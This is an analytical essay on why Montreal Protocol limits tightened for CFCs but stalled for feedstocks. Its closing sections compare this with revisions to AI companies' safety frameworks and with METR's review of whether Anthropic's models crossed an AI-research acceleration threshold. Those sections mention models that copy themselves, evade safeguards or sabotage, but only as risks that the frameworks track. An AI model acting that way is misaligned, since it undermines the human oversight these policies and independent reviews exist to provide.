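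By Thursday the group had provisionally agreed to ask TEAP for an update on feedstock emissions in its 2027 report. To reach that agreement, the proponents had dropped the paragraphs inviting countries to share data on emissions from particular processes. The group could not agree on whether to ask TEAP for scenarios of how feedstock emissions might affect the ozone layer.

The group also could not agree on halon-1301, which factories use to make the insecticide fipronil. Some delegates did not see why the decision should single out that chemical. The proponents offered to refer instead to any feedstock for which TEAP had calculated exceptionally high emissions, but the group did not agree to that either. On Friday some parties argued that no decision was needed because the panels were already doing the work. Others replied that the panels had said they would welcome more guidance. The group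 closed without a compromise, so the request for an update lapsed too.

Reimann and colleagues published their scenarios five months later, in April 2026. This gave the parties much of the analysis they had failed to request, but it came from independent researchers, and the parties had made no commitment to discuss it. Several of the researchers have also worked on the treaty's official assessments, which makes the paper harder to dismiss.

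It had little visible effect on that year's negotiations. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that feedstocks came up at the July talks in Bangkok mainly in questions to TEAP's chemicals committee. The committee began by noting that the treaty does not control feedstocks. It told the European Union that demand for two chemicals used to make non-stick plastics was driving the recent growth in emissions, and promised new estimates in its next report.

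None of the five proposals that governments submitted before the November meeting in Kigali concerned feedstocks, and the Ozone Secretariat's account of the meeting mentions no decision on feedstocks.

### What the parties could change

Governments can reduce leaks without changing the treaty, which allows any party to adopt stricter rules at home. EU law already prohibits intentional releases that are not technically necessary and requires companies to report the emissions from each feedstock, including losses in transport and storage. Some reductions would not require new chemistry. For example, factories that make HFC-125 also produce CFC-114 and CFC-115 as by-products. No current process uses these by-products, so the factories could separate and destroy them.

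The parties could also use an ordinary decision at an annual meeting to encourage such measures or ask for emissions data. This would be quick, but countries could ignore the decision. A binding duty to report emissions would probably require an amendment, as the reporting duties for quarantine methyl bromide and HFC-23 did. The 2016 rule on destroying HFC-23 could be a model for a rule on feedstock leaks.

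Ending some feedstock uses altogether would also require an amendment rather than an adjustment, because even a limit of zero does not apply to feedstock. The wording may leave some room for argument, since a tonne that leaks has not been "entirely used" as feedstock, and the parties could in principle decide to count leaks as production. But any leak of a chemical whose limit is already zero would then put the country in breach, which would make the change very hard to agree on.

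Susan Solomon, who co-wrote the paper, told Winn that the chemical industry is usually willing to switch and has thousands of other chemicals to choose from. The difficulty of switching will vary by product. Banning carbon tetrachloride as a feedstock would do the most for ozone, but it could make some HFC substitutes scarcer or more expensive while countries are trying to meet the Kigali limits. A leak rule would avoid much of that conflict. If it were an amendment, its effect would depend on whether the largest producing countries ratified it.

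## Why the limits tightened, and why some did not

In a little over five years, the parties turned a 50% cut in developed countries' CFC use into a complete phase-out and then brought its date forward by four years. They have not changed the feedstock exemption in 36 years. Most research on the treaty covers the CFC years, and researchers disagree about why the limits tightened so fast then. Some argue that rich countries wanted to make the cuts anyway. Others credit the threat of lost trade, payments to developing countries, expert advice on technology, or chemical research prompted by the treaty.

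These explanations are more compatible than they seem because they concern different decisions. A government has to want cuts at home before it proposes them abroad. Other governments then have to join the treaty, and its members have to agree to further cuts.

### Whether countries would have cut CFCs anyway

Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States drove the treaty and that a comparison of domestic costs and benefits drove the United States. EPA's estimates for the country at the time, in billions of 1985 dollars, were:

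| | All parties make the 1987 cuts | Only the United States makes them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA projected more than five million extra deaths by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if CFC use fell by half. On these figures, the United States would have gained 65 times what it spent even if it had acted alone.

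Sunstein concedes that the figures are shaky, and EPA may have wanted a high figure. They depend heavily on the discount rate, which sets how much a future benefit counts today. The analysts chose a fairly low rate. At 2% a year, a benefit of $1 million a century from now is worth about $138,000 today. At 5% it is worth $7,600, roughly 95% less. But even if the benefit of acting alone were 95% smaller, it would still be $69 billion, more than three times the cost, so a large error would not change the conclusion.

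There is also evidence that the numbers influenced the decision. Within the Reagan administration, the budget office was sceptical of strict controls and EPA favoured them. Sunstein quotes a senior participant who called a similar study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers "a major break". Daniel Magraw, commenting on a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, criticised cost-benefit analysis as unreliable. That is a fair warning about using it to choose a policy, but Sunstein's claim is about what persuaded officials, and a poor estimate could have persuaded them.

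If the United States gained by acting alone, it is less obvious why it wanted a treaty. EPA's projections of ozone loss give the reason:

| | No controls | United States cuts alone | All parties cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

American cuts alone would have helped for some decades, but by 2100 growth in other countries would have cancelled nearly all of their effect. The United States therefore had a good reason to cut, and a much stronger reason to get other countries to cut too.

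The economists Todd Sandler and James Murdoch went further and argued that the early treaty mostly recorded cuts that countries would have made without it. The ozone layer is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from protecting it, whoever pays. A country acting in its own interest will cut CFCs until cutting another tonne would cost it more than it gains, ignoring the benefit to others. If all countries behave this way, the result is a Nash equilibrium, in which none can do better by changing only its own choice. Richer countries would then be expected to cut more, because they can afford more protection.

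Sandler and Murdoch (1994), in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, compared countries' CFC cuts in the late 1980s with national income and two measures of their preferences, and found that these three variables accounted for most of the differences between countries. The economists concluded that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation". The published version, *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997), reaches the same conclusion, that the cuts fit Nash behaviour, in which each country does what is best for itself given what the others do. As a check, they had also applied the method to a European treaty on sulphur emissions. They found a different pattern there, which they attributed to sulphur falling more heavily on some countries than on others.

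Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that the World Resources Institute, which compiled the data, had estimated many of the figures rather than collecting them from governments. If a compiler uses national income to fill gaps, for example, the estimates will be strongly linked to income because of how they were made. Wagner concluded that something like this had happened. When he repeated the analysis with the figures that countries had reported to UNEP, the cuts were smaller and the straight-line relationship with income disappeared.

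Murdoch and Sandler replied in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* (2009) that governments in the late 1980s could react only to the figures available then, which were the Institute's. They also worried that changes in stocks had distorted UNEP's figures for the major producers. Their first point is reasonable if the aim is to model what governments believed, but it is much weaker support for a claim about how far countries actually cut.

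Even with perfect data, it would be hard to tell whether the treaty caused early cuts. Britain halved its CFC consumption between 1986 and 1989, almost ten years ahead of the treaty's deadline, according to a report summarised in Hansard (1990). British firms may have wanted to make these cuts even without the treaty, or they may have been preparing for limits they expected.

Production before the treaty is also evidence against voluntary restraint. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) found that world production of the two main CFCs fell by about 3.5% a year from 1974 to 1982, then rose by 6.15% a year from 1983 to 1987, while governments were negotiating. A producer that expects to have to cut a percentage of its earlier output has a reason to raise output first. To test whether this happened, the study modelled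 the United States and the rest of the world as two producers that respond to each other's output, and allowed for economic growth and the price of oil. It found strategic behaviour that raised total production. The test is rough because it treats Europe and Japan as a single producer and has only five years of data from the negotiating period.

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, estimated how CFC production would have changed without a treaty. Using data from around 30 countries between 1976 and 1988, they found that a country's production rose with income up to about $16,000 a head in 1986 dollars and then fell. Most people lived in countries well below that level, so Swanson and Mason projected that world production would triple in fifty years.

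That is probably too high, because the projection assumes that governments would have kept behaving as they did before 1988, when the Ozone Trends Panel reported measured ozone losses over populated latitudes. Some would surely have acted on that news without a treaty. But developing countries seem unlikely to have given up a cheap chemical on their own, and Sunstein notes that many had less to gain, since skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens people with light skin.

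Methyl bromide allows a comparison that doesn't rely on projections. The uses that the treaty limits have almost ended, while quarantine and pre-shipment use, which it never limited, continues on a large scale. The two groups of users have different needs, so the treaty may not explain the whole difference. Still, taking all this evidence together, rich countries would most likely have made some of the early CFC cuts without the treaty, but the world would have stopped far short of a complete phase-out.

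### Trade threats and payments

*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) explains why countries joined the Montreal Protocol and stayed in it.

Suppose there are ten equal countries. If a country cuts its emissions, it loses 5, and all ten countries, including itself, gain 1. A country that acts alone gets 1 − 5 = −4. If all ten act, each gets 10 − 5 = 5. Every country is better off when all ten act than when only one does, but none has a reason to cut its own emissions. When the other nine cut, a country gets 5 if it also cuts and 9 if it doesn't.

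Now suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders. An outsider loses 8 if all nine other countries have joined, and proportionally less if fewer have.

| Other countries that have joined | Result of joining | Result of staying out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 + 1 − 5 = −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 + 1 − 5 = 0 | 4 − 3.6 = 0.4 |
| 5 | 5 + 1 − 5 = 1 | 5 − 4.4 = 0.6 |
| 9 | 9 + 1 − 5 = 5 | 9 − 8 = 1 |

A country gains by joining once five of the other nine have joined. If fewer have joined, the trade ban is too weak, and members leave until the treaty collapses. Above that number, each new member makes staying out more expensive for the rest, so all ten join and no country loses any trade.

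Payments can help a treaty reach the tipping point. With four members, a fifth country would lose 0.4 by joining. But its cuts would be worth 1 to each of the four members, or 4 in total, so they could pay it 0.5 and still gain 3.5 between them. The remaining five countries would then join without payment.

A cheaper substitute has a similar effect. If it lowers the cost of cutting from 5 to 3, joining becomes worthwhile once three others have joined, rather than five. If it lowers the cost to 0.8, a country gains 0.2 by cutting alone, so it has reason to cut even without the ban or the payments. According to EPA's figures, the United States stood to gain by cutting alone in 1987, when it was also one of the largest markets for CFCs.

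In Barrett's account, the treaty's ban on trade with non-parties worked as it does in the example. Countries joined, so members never had to impose it. The threat was believable because carrying it out served members' own interests. Without a ban, production could move to countries outside the treaty, and members' firms would lose business. Experts found it impractical to extend the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and Barrett notes that the extension proved unnecessary.

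Barrett also credits the Multilateral Fund, the permanence of the limits and their coverage of consumption as well as production. China and India considered the new Fund and the stricter trade rules at about the same time, so their decisions to join cannot show how much each measure contributed.

The Kyoto Protocol shows what can happen without a credible penalty. It required Canada to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 6% below their 1990 level by 2008–2012, but in 2005 they were 25% above the 1990 level. A country that exceeded its Kyoto limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the limit for that period needed the country's consent, so it could hold out for one high enough to offset the penalty. The United States stayed out of the protocol and lost nothing by doing so.

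Barrett acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Replacing CFCs was cheap compared with replacing fossil fuels, and the firms that made CFCs were best placed to sell the replacements. He calls the starting conditions for the ozone treaty "unusually favourable".

In *Why cooperate?*, Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) statistically modelled countries' decisions to ratify the Protocol, allowing each decision to depend on the others. They rejected free riding as an explanation. The result is consistent with the threat of trade restrictions removing the reward for staying out, but it is equally consistent with most countries simply wanting the limits.

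The larger gap in the trade explanation is that it explains why countries joined, but not why the limits were strict. Ten countries could all join a treaty that required very little. The threat of a trade ban does help keep a tighter limit in place once the parties have adopted it, because a member that loses a vote on an adjustment can escape the limit only by leaving the treaty, and would then face the ban. With a new amendment, this pressure comes much later. Countries that have not ratified the 2016 HFC limits can trade HFCs freely with members until 2033.

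### How each cut made the next one cheaper

In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the environmental policy scholar Edward Parson looks to the treaty's expert panels to explain why the limits tightened. The book describes a loop in which the parties revised the limits, firms responded with new technology, and the panels reported the results back to the parties. Use of the chemicals fell by nearly 95% within ten years, faster than even the boldest forecasts.

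In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Parson explains that governments often ask how far an industry could cut its pollution but seldom get a useful answer, because the people who know work for the industry. In 1979, two American studies tried to find the largest possible cut in the country's CFC use at any price. The Rand Corporation estimated 25% and the National Academy of Sciences estimated 50%. Supporters of deeper cuts could not prove that more was possible.

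The treaty's technology panel did much better with many of the same kinds of people. Organisers set it up hurriedly in late 1988, with little political supervision. They divided it into groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams and other uses, and filled these mainly with engineers from companies that used the chemicals. They excluded CFC producers until 1990 because negotiators did not trust them. The panel repeatedly concluded that users could cut further and faster than people had thought, and its forecasts usually proved right or slightly too cautious.

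Companies sent good people to the panel's working groups because they needed help replacing CFCs. The 1987 treaty had already required a 50% cut, and American firms had given up CFC aerosols, the easiest large use to replace, years before. In the groups, competitors could solve problems together with protection from antitrust law and learn which products would soon be in demand. Parson thinks the groups stayed honest because members knew enough to check each other's claims and had different commercial interests. For example, the makers of a substitute wanted a fast transition, while the firms that would have to buy it did not want to be rushed.

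The parties also asked the panels useful questions. UNEP records that they requested the "earliest, technically feasible dates" for ending the use of methyl chloroform, along with the costs. Such a question encourages experts to work out how soon a phase-out is possible, rather than to raise objections to a proposed date. The parties later made the end date for methyl chloroform nine years earlier.

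Parson's evidence is a detailed history, so it cannot show what would have happened without the panels. Du Pont had announced its exit from CFCs before the technology panel existed. And by Parson's own account, the panels depended on the limits. Where firms thought they could block further controls, they did not send their best people, and the reports were weak. The critical-use reviews for methyl bromide had some of the same problem, because growers gained from showing that alternatives did not work and the reviewing committee could not verify all their claims.

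Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tests the related idea that the treaty caused firms and scientists to work on substitutes. She counts the American patents and scientific articles that mention any of 14 HCFCs and HFCs, which experts at the time considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Chemical research might have been growing anyway, so she compares these counts with those for 28 hazardous air pollutants that have similar industrial uses and had similar patent trends before 1987, but have nothing to do with ozone.

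Before the treaty, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 patents a year. From 1988 to 1992, it appeared in about 21 more a year than expected from the comparison, an increase of almost 400%. The number of articles per year, about 2 before the treaty, rose by 13.

This method counts a patent several times if it mentions several substitutes, as nearly 40% of them do. Dugoua therefore repeats the test with the 14 chemicals treated as one. She builds a weighted mix of air pollutants that matched their patent record up to 1985, then uses it to predict the later years without the treaty. She estimates that the treaty added 84 patents a year, or about 135%, and 49 articles, or about 177%. These smaller estimates are still large, and they are safer to rely on.

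After the treaty was signed, patents on substitutes climbed gradually over several years. Dugoua argues that firms with finished inventions would have rushed to patent them before a competitor did. This counts against the view that companies already had the substitutes and were waiting for a market, though Sunstein, among others, writes that American firms had begun moving to alternatives before the treaty. Of the 566 firms that patented in this area after 1987, 87% had never done so before, and these newcomers produced 43% of the patents. Du Pont and its competitor Allied are a partial exception. They probably did have something ready, since within weeks of the signing both applied for patents that other inventors went on to cite heavily.

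Dugoua also considers whether worried consumers pushed firms into the research. Six of the 14 substitutes had only industrial uses that shoppers never see, such as cleaning precision parts. Patents on almost all six rose sharply too.

The effect of the science is harder to rule out. The Trends Panel reported in March 1988, six months after the signing, and its findings gave firms a reason to expect tough limits whatever the treaty required. Those findings affected CFC substitutes but not the air pollutants in the comparison, so Dugoua's method would attribute their effect to the treaty. Her estimates also include the effects of the 1990 and 1992 revisions and of the national laws that followed. They therefore measure how research changed after governments and scientists turned against CFCs, not the effect of the 1987 text alone.

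Her results nonetheless suggest how a modest treaty can lead to deeper cuts. Barrett argued in 1994 that large groups of countries sign environmental treaties only when cuts are so cheap that they would make many of them without a treaty, which makes the treaties nearly pointless. Dugoua accepts that the 1987 limits were modest. But they were binding, so firms had to look for substitutes, and what they found lowered the expected cost of the next cut. In the example above, research that lowers the cost from 5 to 3 makes a treaty possible with fewer founding members. By the same logic, a group that could agree only on a 50% cut in 1987 could afford a full phase-out three years later.

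Research lowers the cost of a cut, but governments will not act on the lower cost until someone they trust tells them about it. The panels Parson describes filled that role.

### The six cases compared

All of these studies concern CFCs, where the limits tightened. The table sets that case beside the other five.

| Case | Substitutes | Producers' and users' interests | Funding for developing countries | Independent measurement | Revision without ratification | Direction of change |
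| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFCs and halons | For nearly all uses by 1992 | Largest producer expected to profit from substitutes | Multilateral Fund from 1990 | Strong | Yes | Tightened in 1990 and 1992 |
| Methyl bromide | For some crops | Growers bore the cost | Fund projects | Weak, because of natural sources | Yes | Tightened in 1995 and 1997, loosened by exemptions from 2005 |
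| HCFCs | For most uses | China, the largest producer, objected at first | "Stable and sufficient" funding promised in 2007 | Strong | Yes, except for the 1999 production limits | Tightened in 1995, 1999 and 2007, slightly loosened in 2018 |
| HFCs | For many uses, less proven in extreme heat | Mixed | Promised in 2016, below estimated need in 2026 | Good in some regions | No for the first limits, yes for later changes | First limits in 2016, no earlier dates since |
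| Unreported CFC-11 and HFC-23 | Legal foam chemicals for CFC-11, incineration for HFC-23 | Illegal production and venting saved money | Request for HFC-23 money failed in 2025 | Strong in East Asia | Already zero for CFC-11, untested for HFC-23 | Unchanged |
| Feedstocks | Vary by product, but plants can control leaks | Growing industry would bear the cost | None, since there is no limit to comply with | Strong for world totals, disputed for sources | No | Unchanged |

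In every major tightening, the parties had reason to think that most users could switch in time, and they made concessions to those who could not. For CFCs, they allowed essential-use exemptions and gave developing countries a ten-year delay. For HCFCs, they permitted a small amount for servicing old equipment, and for HFCs, they set schedules that never reach zero.

These concessions probably made the tighter limits possible, but their design mattered. The HCFC allowances have a low ceiling, while the treaty set no ceiling on the methyl bromide exemption, so in 2005 the United States could receive an exemption larger than its 2004 limit.

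In each of these cases, a large government or company had also already committed to something close to the new limit. Du Pont had set its own end dates for CFCs before both the London and the Copenhagen meetings. When the parties adopted the 2005 deadline for methyl bromide, American law already banned it from 2001. The European Union had decided to end the use of new HCFCs by 2010, and it was cutting HFCs before the Kigali meeting. Once a government has imposed a cost on its own firms, those firms want their foreign competitors to bear it too.

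However, an early mover is not enough to tighten international limits. In 1983 the United States asked other countries to ban CFC aerosols, which it had banned five years earlier. Sunstein points out that a wider ban would have cost Americans almost nothing. European governments refused, partly because Britain earned a good deal from exporting CFCs, and the talks were still stuck at the end of 1984. The European Union is in a similar position on feedstocks today. Its plants already follow stricter rules, but nearly all the world's production is elsewhere.

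Britain changed its position after its main CFC producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, changed its own. The company had opposed controls on CFCs for years. After 1987, Sunstein writes, it saw that it could make money from the substitutes, and by 1990 the European Community wanted CFC production to end by 2000. The cases where limits tightened and held differ most clearly from the others in that the firms with the most to lose could sell the replacement, or someone compensated them. China dropped its objections to faster HCFC cuts in 2007 after the parties promised more money and a later baseline.

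The weakened and stalled cases lack that feature. A strawberry grower who gives up methyl bromide has higher costs and nothing new to sell. The owner of a plant that burns its HFC-23 has to pay for the incinerator, and the subsidy that once made burning it profitable has ended. Makers of non-stick plastics would have to pay to stop their feedstocks from leaking.

Independent measurement matters less than the CFC case suggests. The parties tightened the methyl bromide limits although scientists could not say how much of the gas came from farms. They have good atmospheric data on HFC-23 and a binding duty to destroy it where practicable, but they have responded to the gap between measured and reported emissions only with voluntary steps and requests for more analysis. Measurement seems most useful when a clear rule already exists. It helped end illegal CFC-11 production within about a year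 because any new production was an offence.

The ability to revise a limit without ratification made tightening faster, but the parties first listed the solvents in 1990 and HFCs in 2016 through amendments that required ratification. They can now revise the HFC limits without ratification but have not done so. Feedstocks are so hard to tackle partly because limiting them would take an amendment, which the main producing countries could decline to ratify.

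### What six cases from one treaty cannot prove

Some of the most likely causes barely vary between the cases. The OECD identified the treaty's main innovations as its funding, its use of expert advice, its procedure for tightening the limits, its compliance system and its trade restrictions. All of these had taken shape by 1992, and they were present both when the limits tightened and when the limits stalled. They may have been essential throughout, but a comparison within the treaty cannot show this because it has no case without them.

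There are also too few cases to tell the possible causes apart. Five features, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the table has six rows. Several entries are judgements that another reader could make differently, such as whether HFC producers gained or lost overall.

The cases are also not independent. HCFCs and HFCs came into wide use because the parties banned CFCs, and some of the growth in feedstocks comes from making substitutes for HFCs. If Dugoua is right, earlier limits partly led to the substitutes, so the substitutes cannot be treated simply as a cause of later limits. The parties also learned from each round. Delegates who negotiated over HFCs in 2016 knew that the Fund had paid out for 25 years, while delegates in 1990 had no such record to go on.

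Comparing the ozone treaty with others would help, but Kyoto differs from it in nearly every respect. Kyoto had weaker penalties, addressed a problem far more expensive to solve, and did not require developing countries to cut emissions. The HFC limits are a fairer comparison, because Kyoto also covered HFCs. In 2008 Barrett suggested that a separate treaty modelled on Montreal might control them better, though he thought the Protocol itself could not regulate them directly. In 2016 the parties amended the Protocol to do so, and world HFC production began to fall in 2024. This comparison is also flawed, since the parties chose HFCs partly because they were easier to replace than fossil fuels.

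## How AI thresholds have been revised so far

The Montreal Protocol sets caps that get lower on fixed dates. Most AI thresholds instead trigger new requirements. A company may build a model of any ability, but once the model reaches a stated level, the company must add safeguards or stop until it has them. Companies set out these capability thresholds in published policies called safety frameworks. Some governments use a compute threshold, based on the number of calculations used to train a model.

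Companies and governments can tighten a threshold by lowering it, by requiring stricter safeguards once a model reaches it, or by covering more kinds of risk or more systems. They can also change the tests, as the Protocol's parties can revise a chemical's ODP. If a company tests every six months instead of every three, a model can be past the threshold for three months longer before anyone finds out.

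A threshold puts little burden on a company until its models come close to it, and then most of the burden arrives at once. At that point the company has the strongest reason to weaken the threshold, but it also knows the most about where the threshold should have been. If the company changes it, outsiders will often struggle to tell whether it was avoiding the burden or correcting a mistake.

### Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2026

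Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still began with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

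By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy eight times, including five times that year, whereas the Protocol's parties took 31 years to change their treaty's limits eight times. The table lists the main revisions, with reasons from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and from the notes Anthropic published with earlier versions. Anthropic does not label its changes as tighter or looser, so the third column is a judgement.

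| Version | Change | Direction | Anthropic's reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model's ability to copy and sustain itself leads to more testing, no longer to stronger safeguards | Looser | At the level first chosen, the ability did not justify them |
| 2.0 | New threshold for speeding up AI research | Tighter | Progress could outpace the ability to assess risks |
| 2.0 | Interval between full assessments rises from three months to six | Looser | Three months led to rushed tests |
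| 2.0 | A case-by-case argument replaces tests fixed in advance | Unclear | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction | Tighter | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards |
| 2.1 | No duty to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Looser | Abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
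| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser | Theft by a few employees would add little to the risks concerned |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Commitment to halt without adequate safeguards now depends on competitors | Looser | If one company paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace |
| 3.0 | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | Tighter | To create pressure for progress and show how the company weighs risks |
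| 3.1, April 2026 | Research threshold refers to doubled progress, not doubled productivity | Unclear | Readers had found the old wording ambiguous |
| 3.2, April 2026 | An oversight trust can demand outside review of risk reports | Tighter | None given |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear | To match the threat more closely |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Research threshold not met if AI only offsets a slowdown | Looser | Progress might then continue without accelerating |
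| 3.4 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all with regular clearance | Looser | Some material is too sensitive for a growing company |
| 3.4 | Public risk reports must disclose that they contain redactions | Tighter | None given, though the previous report already did so |

Seven of these changes loosen the policy and five tighten it, but the change to the halt commitment outweighs the rest. Since February 2026, the policy has listed two sets of measures for each threshold: those Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, and those it thinks the whole industry should take, which it "cannot commit" to following alone. For the research threshold, the industry list includes security that could probably withstand hackers backed by leading states. Anthropic's own list includes ambitious security research projects, so the company promises to look for such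 protection but not to have it.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise does not apply if one competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. That seems the most likely situation, and it is also the one that worries people most.

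The reasoning is the same as in the ten-country example, where a country that cut its emissions alone ended up worse off. Anthropic argues that a company pausing alone would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, though it conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. GovAI is concerned that other companies will respond by weakening their own frameworks. In earlier versions of its framework, Anthropic had already reserved the right to lower safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them, so the old commitment was less absolute than its opening sentence suggested.

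The new risk reports benefit outsiders. METR (2026), a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the February 2026 report's section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with its updated review.

The timing of some changes that loosened Anthropic's rules invites suspicion. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. It rewrote the whole policy two weeks after writing that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the research threshold. It narrowed that threshold on 8 July 2026, and its next risk report assessed its models as of a date one week later. Each change also has a possible innocent explanation,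 because a company finds the faults in a threshold by trying to apply it. In February 2026 Anthropic also published a report on sabotage risks for Claude Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with simple evasion.

In October 2024 Anthropic also reported four lapses in following its own policy, including a round of tests that finished three days late. It changed the policy's wording in response to three of them, and in response to the late tests it doubled the interval between tests. Anthropic could make these changes itself, whereas a country that misses a limit under the Montreal Protocol can ask for more time and money but can't change the limit on its own.

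### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, added a clause on competitors ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI (2023) published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 as a trial version. Under it, OpenAI rated models from low to critical risk and said it would not release any rated above medium (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, replaced the four ratings with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Under this version, OpenAI may release a model with High capability once its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

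This change is smaller than it looks, because the first version applied its medium limit to the risk left after safeguards. OpenAI could already have released a very capable model if its safeguards were good enough. Whether the new rule is tighter or looser depends on what counts as "sufficiently". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the requirements as stronger. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by a critic of the companies' safety policies, calls the new version clearly better organised and welcomes its coverage of misaligned models used inside the company. But it objects that the framework does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, which makes it hard to hold the company accountable.

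The clause on competitors is looser. OpenAI may "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported when the framework appeared. OpenAI reasons that its safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same capability elsewhere. It must first confirm that this has happened, conclude that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce it publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

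Those conditions, particularly the last one, are stricter than they first appear, but they still allow safeguards to weaken gradually. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100 and OpenAI's scored 80. If a competitor released a dangerous model with safeguards at 40, OpenAI could lower its own to 41. A third company with a similar rule could do the same, using the same competitor as its benchmark. Safeguards at all three companies would then be close to the weakest developer's level, although the other two could each truthfully claim to be doing better. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

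The second version also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and pointed out that the first version described the critical level as a model able to talk almost anyone into acting on a belief against their own interests. It is hard to see why that ability would be a catastrophic risk in 2023 but not in 2025. Fortune reported that several other experts praised the second version's clearer risk categories and its greater attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards.

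Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, took the opposite approach to persuasion. It published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The February version tightened the framework, at least on paper, by recommending levels of security against theft for each threshold. The September version tightened it further by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes situations. It also extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. But Google DeepMind treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry because, it argues, they do little for society unless other developers adopt them. All three companies therefore make some of their safeguards depend on what other developers do.

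### Anthropic's research threshold in November 2026

The threshold that Anthropic narrowed in July is meant to catch the point at which AI greatly accelerates its own development. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles for reasons likely to involve automation. Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one. The policy gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple every year, so that a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by

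3 × 3 = 9.

A year at double speed would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, not by 18, because progress compounds.

The pace must also be double both the pace Anthropic would now expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained in the past without that help. Suppose its models once improved by 10 points a year on some scale, and without AI would now improve by only 6. If AI raises this to 12, it has doubled the rate of progress, but the threshold is 20. Anthropic wrote the July revision for cases like this. It argues that if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue steadily without speeding up. The argument is reasonable, but a laboratory in that position would still depend heavily on AI for its research, and the safeguards are partly meant to address that dependence.

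Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR had read the private version, and on 5 November it published two reports. By its calculation, one set of Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. That is only 0.03 below two, a difference far too small for anyone to measure, so the public statement that the factor was below two conveyed more confidence than the evidence allowed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that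 they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

The second report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers the following months. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main statistical estimate was 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Staff told METR in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. If the threshold had referred to productivity, as some readers of version 3.0 thought it did, Anthropic would have passed it long before.

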